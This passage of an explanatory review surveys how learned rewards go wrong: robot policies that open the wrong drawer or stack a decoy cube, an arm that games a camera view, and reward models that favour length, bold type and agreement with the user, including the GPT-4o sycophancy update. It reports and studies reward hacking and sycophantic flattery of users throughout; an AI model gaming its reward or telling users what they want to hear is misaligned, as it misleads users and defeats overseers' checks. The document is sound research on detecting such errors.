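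The effect also appeared on a real arm, in a setup built to match the simulation. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies there without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on the simulator's measure in 10.0%, and those trained on Robometer in 24.2%. The last two differ by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). The success rate was 10.8% for the starting policy, 20.0% with the simulator's measure and 17.5% with Robometer.

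### Why the usual checks pass

Someone testing Robometer before training would have found little wrong with it unless they looked at wrong-object failures separately. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, that rate was only 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

The first figure hides the second because wrong-object failures were only 72 of the 424 failures. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and successes outscored them 91.4% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

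$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Success rose after training, which is what people usually check. But under the reweighting formula, successes and wrong-object failures can both become more common at the expense of low-scoring attempts. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32.

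Luo and colleagues also rescored the same frames with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. When it was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell below 0.02. Robometer's scores evidently reflected whether the instruction was about opening a drawer, but not which drawer it specified. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake with the top-drawer instruction.

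This may explain why Robometer did so well with the bowl. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on pairs of recordings with different instructions, teaching it to assign zero progress to the recording that didn't match the instruction. They drew the pairs from across a dataset of more than a million recordings, so the two would rarely have shown the same scene. Such pairs can teach a model to tell a bowl from a drawer without requiring it to tell the middle drawer from the upper one. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

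### A prediction made before training

If this explanation is right, it should predict where wrong-object failures will increase. Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second simulated task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack usually replaced a correct one. The prediction therefore depended on whether wrong stacks scored higher than correct stacks, not on whether they scored higher than the average attempt.

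Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made with the cube that started in the lower of two positions. In tests with a nearly identical red decoy cube, correct stacks averaged 0.55 when the cube started in the upper position and 0.73 when it started in the lower one. Stacks made with the decoy averaged 0.52 from the upper position and 0.67 from the lower. Before training, Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the decoy started in the lower position, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to zero.

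In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the upper position, but the policy trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more clearly than it did the near-red one, and the policy had to choose one position for both decoys. Averaged over the two, Robometer's scores favoured the target's position. Luo and colleagues predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which again disappeared.

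Robometer's higher scores for the lower position might themselves be a sign of agent-tracking, since the arm takes a different path to each position. But the cube left on the table is also in a different place, and either difference could affect the score.

### Putting the other drawer back

Luo and colleagues' fix helps show whether the high score for opening the wrong drawer came from the arm's movement or the drawer's. After each simulated attempt, they reset the simulator to each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. They return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, leave the robot and the named objects as they were in that frame, and render the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction.

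| Attempt | Average score on original frames | Average score with unnamed objects put back |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Other drawer failures | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Target cube stacked | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Decoy cube stacked | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The scores for other drawer failures are calculated from the published averages and counts. The two stacking rows come from the arrangement in which wrong stacks increased.

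Body tracking alone can't explain Robometer's scores on these tasks. The robot's pose is the same in both columns, but the score for opening the wrong drawer drops by 0.42 points, to the level of the other failures, and the score for stacking the decoy drops almost to nothing. The extra credit therefore depended largely on the object's movement.

It doesn't rule out a reward that needs both a moving arm and a moving drawer. Testing that would take something like a clip of a drawer pulled open by a thread. The odd look of the new drawer frames may also have lowered their scores. This is less of a worry with the cubes. The gripper has let go by the end of a stacking attempt, so the last frame shows only an empty block and two cubes on the table.

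Another difficulty is that the new drawer frames show an empty pull at the upper drawer, but an empty pull at the middle one is of most interest, because a reward might be high for the right movement only in the right place. That seems unlikely for Robometer, which could barely identify the right drawer from the instruction. But Luo and colleagues didn't run this test on RoboReward-8B, so its high scores for the wrong drawer could still have come from the arm.

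Training on the re-rendered frames mostly removed the problem. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased wrong stacks to 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the frames without putting anything back, wrong-object failures still grew on both tasks, so re-rendering alone can't explain the improvement.

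They also tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. It failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful openings also nudged another drawer. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Re-rendering avoids the problem because it removes the credit for moving the other drawer without adding a penalty, but it requires a simulator during training and a list of the objects the instruction names.

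### An arm on the camera's line of sight

In a 2025 student project at Stanford, the learned reward depended on how the arm looked. A simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3, a general-purpose vision-language model from Google, scored images of the scene. Before training, the students checked whether the scores rose as the gripper got closer. The correlation between score and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper and target were side by side in the camera's view, but −0.2 when the gripper was in front of or behind the target.

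In more than 80% of 100 test attempts, the trained arm exploited this by stopping its gripper in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight through the target, where it looked close to the target but could be well in front of or behind it. Only 7% of attempts reached the target. The students then repeated the training with half of the simulated arms filmed from the front and half from the side. Success rose to 41%, the clustering along the line of sight disappeared, and most of the remaining misses were small.

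The gripper's position is the task state here, so a good reward should follow it. But this reward followed the gripper's position in the image instead of in space, much like the raters' approval of the hand in front of the camera in 2017. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in models that generate robot videos, which learned to hide physical errors behind blur, shadows and obstructions. A second camera helps when the first can't show what happened, but it would probably do little in the wrong-drawer case, where the drawer was in plain view.

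### What training adds to a fixed test

A fixed test of Robometer alone could not have produced the stacking results. The same reward model, with the same preference for one position, raised the rate of wrong stacks to 69% or lowered it to zero, depending on where the cubes were. The effect of a reward error depends on which attempts the starting policy already makes and which of them can replace each other.

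The result also depends on the training method. In more restricted experiments, Luo and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4, so the usual practice of checking the success rate would have revealed the problem. Across both tasks and two reward models, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 such runs, but in none of the six drawer runs with the other reward model, LIV, which compares the final image with the instruction.

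Their prediction method needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts for one training run. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in all nine of their studies of full training, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The size of the change is harder to predict. One control reward was a classifier trained on labelled outcomes. For that reward, reweighting the starting policy's attempts predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 16 points.

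These nine studies cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward. Each policy was built for a single task and had about 250 million trainable parameters. The bowl and corn experiments used a much more general policy but trained only a small network that steers it. A large policy that trains on many tasks at once might learn from other tasks which drawer to open, or it might find more ways to raise the score.

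Luo and colleagues sorted attempts into only three groups: successes, wrong-object failures and everything else. The third group includes both empty pulls at the middle drawer and attempts in which the arm never reached the chest. Robometer training shrank this group from 69% of attempts to about 49%, but empty pulls could have become more common within it without affecting the published counts. To find out, someone could label the empty pulls in one batch of the starting policy's attempts and compare their average score with the batch average.

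## Length and style in reward models for text

Counterfactual pairs are much easier to make for text than for robots, because a researcher can rewrite a chatbot's answer and score it again within seconds. But making an answer longer usually changes its content too, so the effect of length is hard to isolate.

### A reward for length alone

By 2023, several teams had noticed that language models gave longer answers after training on a learned reward, but they mostly blamed the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in three settings, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. In WebGPT, people chose between two long answers to a general question. In Stack, upvotes determined which answer to a technical question counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and its instructions (for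 example, to be unhelpful) determined which one counted as worse.

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gain in reward would remain if the answers had not become longer. They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward before and after training within each group k:

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

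Here n_k is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. They attributed the rest of the overall gain to longer answers. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
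| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average length after training on the length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few of the trained answers were as short as the original ones. With triple the penalty for leaving the starting policy, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers had nearly reached a length limit before training.

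The length-only reward is 1 − |length/L − 1|, so it peaks when an answer reaches a target length L. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 117 tokens would score 0.75. Training on this formula did about as well as training on the learned reward in all three settings, so a higher win rate is no evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length. The learned rewards may still have captured more than length, since about half of the gain on Stack came at equal length.

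The judges in these comparisons were language models simulating human annotators, and they may have liked long answers themselves. Even so, length-only training must have changed something besides length. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens, longer than those from length-only training, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for leaving the starting policy discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

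### The reward model as the source

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from getting longer by changing the optimiser. They strengthened the penalty, rescaled the rewards, left long answers out of training or subtracted points for length. Some of these runs failed to train, and the others still produced longer answers than the starting model.

The reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Among eight answers to the same question, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The labels were much less strongly related to length. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56%, 60% and 63% of them, respectively.

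On Stack, the researchers removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation fell to −0.09, and a policy trained on the new reward gave answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training. These answers won 57% of comparisons against the standard policy's answers. Since the training algorithm was the same, this is good evidence that the reward model was the main cause of the growth in length.

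Balancing worked less well on WebGPT, where it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, and on RLCD, where the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave similar scores to both answers in most training pairs. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. The models may therefore have learned to rely on length from a few easy pairs.

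### What a correlation leaves open

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless replies, and longer answers tended to score higher. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounding feature, much as Tien and colleagues treat the extra inputs to a robot's reward.

A correlation like this can reveal a possible problem, but it can't establish that the reward tracks the agent, because the 4,000 answers differed in content as well as length. A reward model that counted correct facts and ignored length would produce the same upward slope if longer answers contained more facts.

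The slope also varies with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible curve to the rewards of models trained on the same Anthropic data in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest ones. This pattern would make sense if very short answers often leave something out, but a learned shortcut could also produce it.

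### Bold type, paragraphs and exclamation marks

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because removing bold type from an answer doesn't change its words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs for each of several features by deleting the feature from answers that had it. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open models. The version with bold type won at least 89% of the time with five of the seven models, and 99% with one of them. The version with exclamation marks won more often with four models, and the version without them won more often with the other three.

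These pairs show that bold type itself changes the score, which a correlation could not show. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of the effect. If bold type added a thousandth of a point to every answer, the bold version would win every time, but the bonus would almost never change which of two answers of different quality scored higher.

A small amount of data can teach a reward model to favor bold type. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on data from which they had removed all examples with bold type, and it scored the bold version of a response higher 57.5% of the time. After they added pairs in which the bold version always won, which made up 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 88%.

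*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured how much style matters when two answers differ in quality. The study split the answer pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by whether the better answer had more or less of a given stylistic feature.

| Feature | FsfairX (8B): better answer has more, less | INF-ORM (70B): better answer has more, less |
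|---|---|---|
| Length | 95%, 78% | 97%, 96% |
| Paragraphs | 93%, 76% | 98%, 94% |
| Exclamation marks | 91%, 71% | 98%, 91% |

The figures are accuracies. The smaller model, from 2024, did much worse when the better answer was plainer, while the larger model was almost unaffected by length. But each column uses different pairs of answers, and the pairs in which the plainer answer is better may be harder to judge.

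### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a small stylistic bonus outweighs an error. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

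Their benchmark, RM-Bench, tests this trade-off on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer or, for safety prompts, a suitable and an unsuitable one. Each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In Easy comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed or has more formatting, and in Hard comparisons, the incorrect answer does. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

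| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

When the styles match, these models pick the correct answer in roughly 75–80% of cases. Their Hard scores are near 50% because their preference for the richer style roughly cancels out their preference for the correct answer. The 70-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, although length hardly affected its accuracy on RewardBench.

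More recent results are only slightly better. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five open reward models and got Hard scores from 45% to 60%, averaging 52.5%. The best was a small second-generation Skywork model.

The Hard comparisons don't isolate style completely. GPT-4o wrote the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. On general knowledge, a correct summary averages 40 tokens, while a detailed wrong answer averages more than 400 and may be mostly true. The plain-text versions should differ from the Markdown ones only in formatting, but on the safety prompts they are less than half as long. The test therefore measures whether correctness outweighs style and extra detail together. This is fair in mathematics, because a detailed solution with the wrong result is still wrong. The best model of 2024 ranked the correct answer higher in only 28% of the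 Hard mathematics comparisons.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds JudgeBiasBench from human-labelled pairs of answers and tests one feature at a time. A language model rewrites the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to weaken it, while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. A second model removes any pair in which the worse answer now seems to be the better one. The score is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong after the rewriting.

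| Reward model | Length | Formatting | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% |

The newer Skywork models, in the first two rows, are much less sensitive than the older one in the third. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to more and better preference data. Accuracy on the unedited pairs doesn't predict these results. The first and fourth models both get 83% of those pairs right, but across all nine features that apply to reward models, the fourth changes twice as many correct judgments to wrong ones.

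Some of these reversals may be noise, because any rewriting moves scores a little. Across the nine features, rewriting made 288 of the first model's correct judgments wrong and 243 of its wrong judgments correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Most of the older models show a clearer effect. The filter removed 42% of the length pairs, and it may have removed some because the longer answer misled the filtering model too. If so, the test is missing the pairs most likely to cause errors.

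### When a longer answer deserves more

The main objection to these measurements is that people often want the extra information in a longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects judgments mainly through this information. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers correctness, consistency and tone, and "information mass", which they estimate from how unpredictable the text is (its conditional entropy).

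When GPT-4 was tested as a judge, it evidently didn't favor every kind of length. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals more often than they won, and so did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

This is a good argument against treating the whole correlation as bias, but it doesn't show how much of the preference is justified. Unpredictable text isn't always useful, and an extra paragraph can contain new information that the user didn't want. The experiment also relies on GPT-4's preference for detail, which is itself partly in question. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter answer.

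Comparing answers of equal length, as Singhal and colleagues did, can instead underestimate how much a policy has improved, because it leaves out the value of any information that needs more words.

Another approach is to test whether length affects how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a wordier version of the correct answer, about 480 words long. A reward model may reasonably score the extra explanation higher or lower, but it should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both cases. None of the five models did. An older one, based on DeBERTa, chose the shorter correct answers about half the time but usually chose the longer ones. Several newer models were more likely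 to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for length from the training data went too far.

In the JudgeBiasBench table, lengthening the worse answer still reversed some correct judgments by both second-generation Skywork models. A reward model may favour length in open conversation and penalise it in mathematics, so a single figure for its length bias can be misleading. If a longer and a shorter answer are both correct, checking correctness can't show which is better.

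For that comparison, researchers need people's opinions of counterfactual pairs. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that a language model asked to change one feature also changes others, for example by correcting typing errors. They therefore rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length, they would lengthen a short answer, shorten the result again, and compare the two rewrites:

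$$\delta = R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened})$$

The typing errors are gone from both versions, so they no longer affect the difference. The method gives the right average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of length. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, in which case their effect on the reward doesn't cancel.

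Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models they tested preferred the wordier answer in 60% of pairs and the one formatted as a list in 89.5%. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, so their preference for lists mostly matched people's. Their choices differed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness.

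The study measured five features, including agreement with the user. Their average correlation with the reward models' choices was 0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. If the reward models had only copied people's taste for these features, the two correlations should have been similar. The difference suggests that the features coincided with better answers in the training data, and that the reward models learned to favor the features as well as quality.

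Even these pairs differ in more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of added wordiness, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a recommended daily time and a mention of the hormone cortisol. People can judge whether such additions are worth reading, but their votes may also reflect a liking for the style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Such votes alone can't show how much of that preference would remain if users checked the content.

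Real votes can at least show whether reward models exaggerate the preference. Liu, Miao and colleagues collected pairs from the same website in which style conflicted with the users' choice. Their five reward models agreed with the users only 33% of the time on average. Choosing pairs this way makes the result look worse, because some votes are careless, and a careless vote for the plainer answer is more likely to be included.

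They also trained two small language models with one of these reward models and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers separately for quality and wordiness. The first model's answers grew from 274 to 331 words. Quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, while the wordiness rating rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The second model's answers grew by only 17 words, and quality rose more, from 3.85 to 4.02.

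## Agreement with the user: preference data, experiments and a deployed model

Sycophancy is in principle easier to isolate than length, because a researcher can change whether an answer agrees with the user by editing only the user's message, while lengthening an answer always changes its text. Most of the evidence, however, compares different answers to the same message.

### What people's choices reward

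The best-known analysis of preference data describes the data and chatbots of 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were new. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy or an authoritative tone. They then fitted

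$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. This is a Bradley–Terry model with named features instead of a neural network. It predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With all other features held equal, a single feature changed the chance that people chose an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features in every variant of the analysis, though in some variants an authoritative tone predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

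The category is broader than sycophancy. If a user mentions being vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe matches the user's preferences better than a beef recipe, and people should prefer it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model used a seven-step scale to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claim, and also judged whether the claim was valid. The study covered Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

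| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Much of the preference for agreement appears when the user is right. When users made valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts are a better test of sycophancy. For these claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

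Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its large margin fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt. However, the three datasets also differ in many other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. The figures do weaken it as a description of the labels, but a reward model can exaggerate a weak tendency in its data, as Singhal and colleagues found with length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train reward models on the labels they graded, so their audit can't show whether reward models also exaggerate a weak preference for agreement.

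### When a false answer is more convincing

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested how raters and a reward model respond to false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated answers that agreed with them, choosing the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It may largely have been rewarding detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

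Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, so they had little reason to flatter anyone, and they had no internet access. Their mistakes are more like those of the raters who in 2017 approved of the robot hand in front of the camera.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy less common than in unselected answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

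In another test, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish sycophantic from truthful answers to some degree, but the difference affected its scores too little unless the user asked for the truth.

### Reward models that favour the user's mistake

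Shapira and colleagues later tested three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. In others, the user objects to the chatbot's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average scores.

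The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and a lower one on the rest. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was about the same for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

They then checked whether these averages predict behaviour. A separate chatbot answered each prompt several times, and the reward model chose the best answer. As the number of attempts grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest, as the covariance theorems suggest. This test is fairly easy to pass because the prediction and the selection both came from the same reward model, but the prediction did have to carry over from answers written to instructions to answers that another model produced without them.

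Shapira and colleagues also compared two public versions of one model, from before and after preference training with PPO, and found the later version more sycophantic. They didn't train the model themselves, and the reward used to train it may have differed from the three they measured, so the comparison doesn't tie the increase in sycophancy to a known error in the reward.

The two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might reward the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

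### Sycophancy in labels from an AI

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which might avoid human raters' biases. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found that such feedback can reward sycophancy too. They started with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in the experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on these criteria.

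Gaebler and colleagues set the weights by having three open models rank candidate answers with the constitution as a guide, then fitting a reward to each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings therefore favoured sycophancy, even though Gemma had been instructed to mark it down.

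To test for sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the message, obtains new answers, and checks whether the model's judgment changes. Praise for a good poem doesn't count as sycophancy if the model would have praised the poem without seeing the user's opinion.

The sign of a single weight is still weak evidence, because it describes the effect of sycophancy with the other 88 scores held fixed. If two criteria overlap, the fit can give one of them too much weight and the other too little. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with explicit and implicit agreement, and reported only their combined effect.

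Gaebler and colleagues got clearer evidence by varying the weight of a sycophancy penalty in the reward. They selected the highest-scoring answers under each weight and fine-tuned the models on them. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who disliked it. Larger penalties brought the two ratings closer together in all three models. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank when the models rated arguments.

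### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. It explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

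In the first account, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explains that it combines several reward signals, and that this update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

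Adding a signal can reverse a preference even when the main reward stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the correction wins by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer wins by 0.2 points. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

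The update looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy. The user trial was especially unlikely to catch the problem, because if users reward agreement with a thumbs-up, they may also prefer the more agreeable model in a trial.

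The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's checks, but it doesn't show that the thumbs signal caused the problem. The update also changed the model's use of memory and introduced newer data, and OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal or gives rates of sycophancy before and after the update. Even if the signal was responsible, it might have rewarded agreement directly or only weakened another reward that discouraged agreement. One incident also can't show how often training on user feedback has this effect.

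Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a small experiment with the kind of control this case lacks. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, Claude Opus wrote one grading rubric that prioritised the value and one that prioritised its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, changing only the judge's rubric between copies.

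After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to prioritise the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. Prioritising the value gave the higher rate for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. The rubric must have caused the difference, but training with a neutral rubric for the judge gave a rate of 37.9%, so most of the agreement had other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected the 20 values by searching for ones likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random instead, prioritising the value raised the rate for some and lowered it for others.

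### Sycophancy in recent models

Memory may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a general effect. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported such an effect in all 14 models they tested. Their test, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement with claims that are false, contested or impossible to verify. An answer fails if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting.

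When the models had no information about the user, their failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate across all the models was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to what the profile said, not just to its presence.

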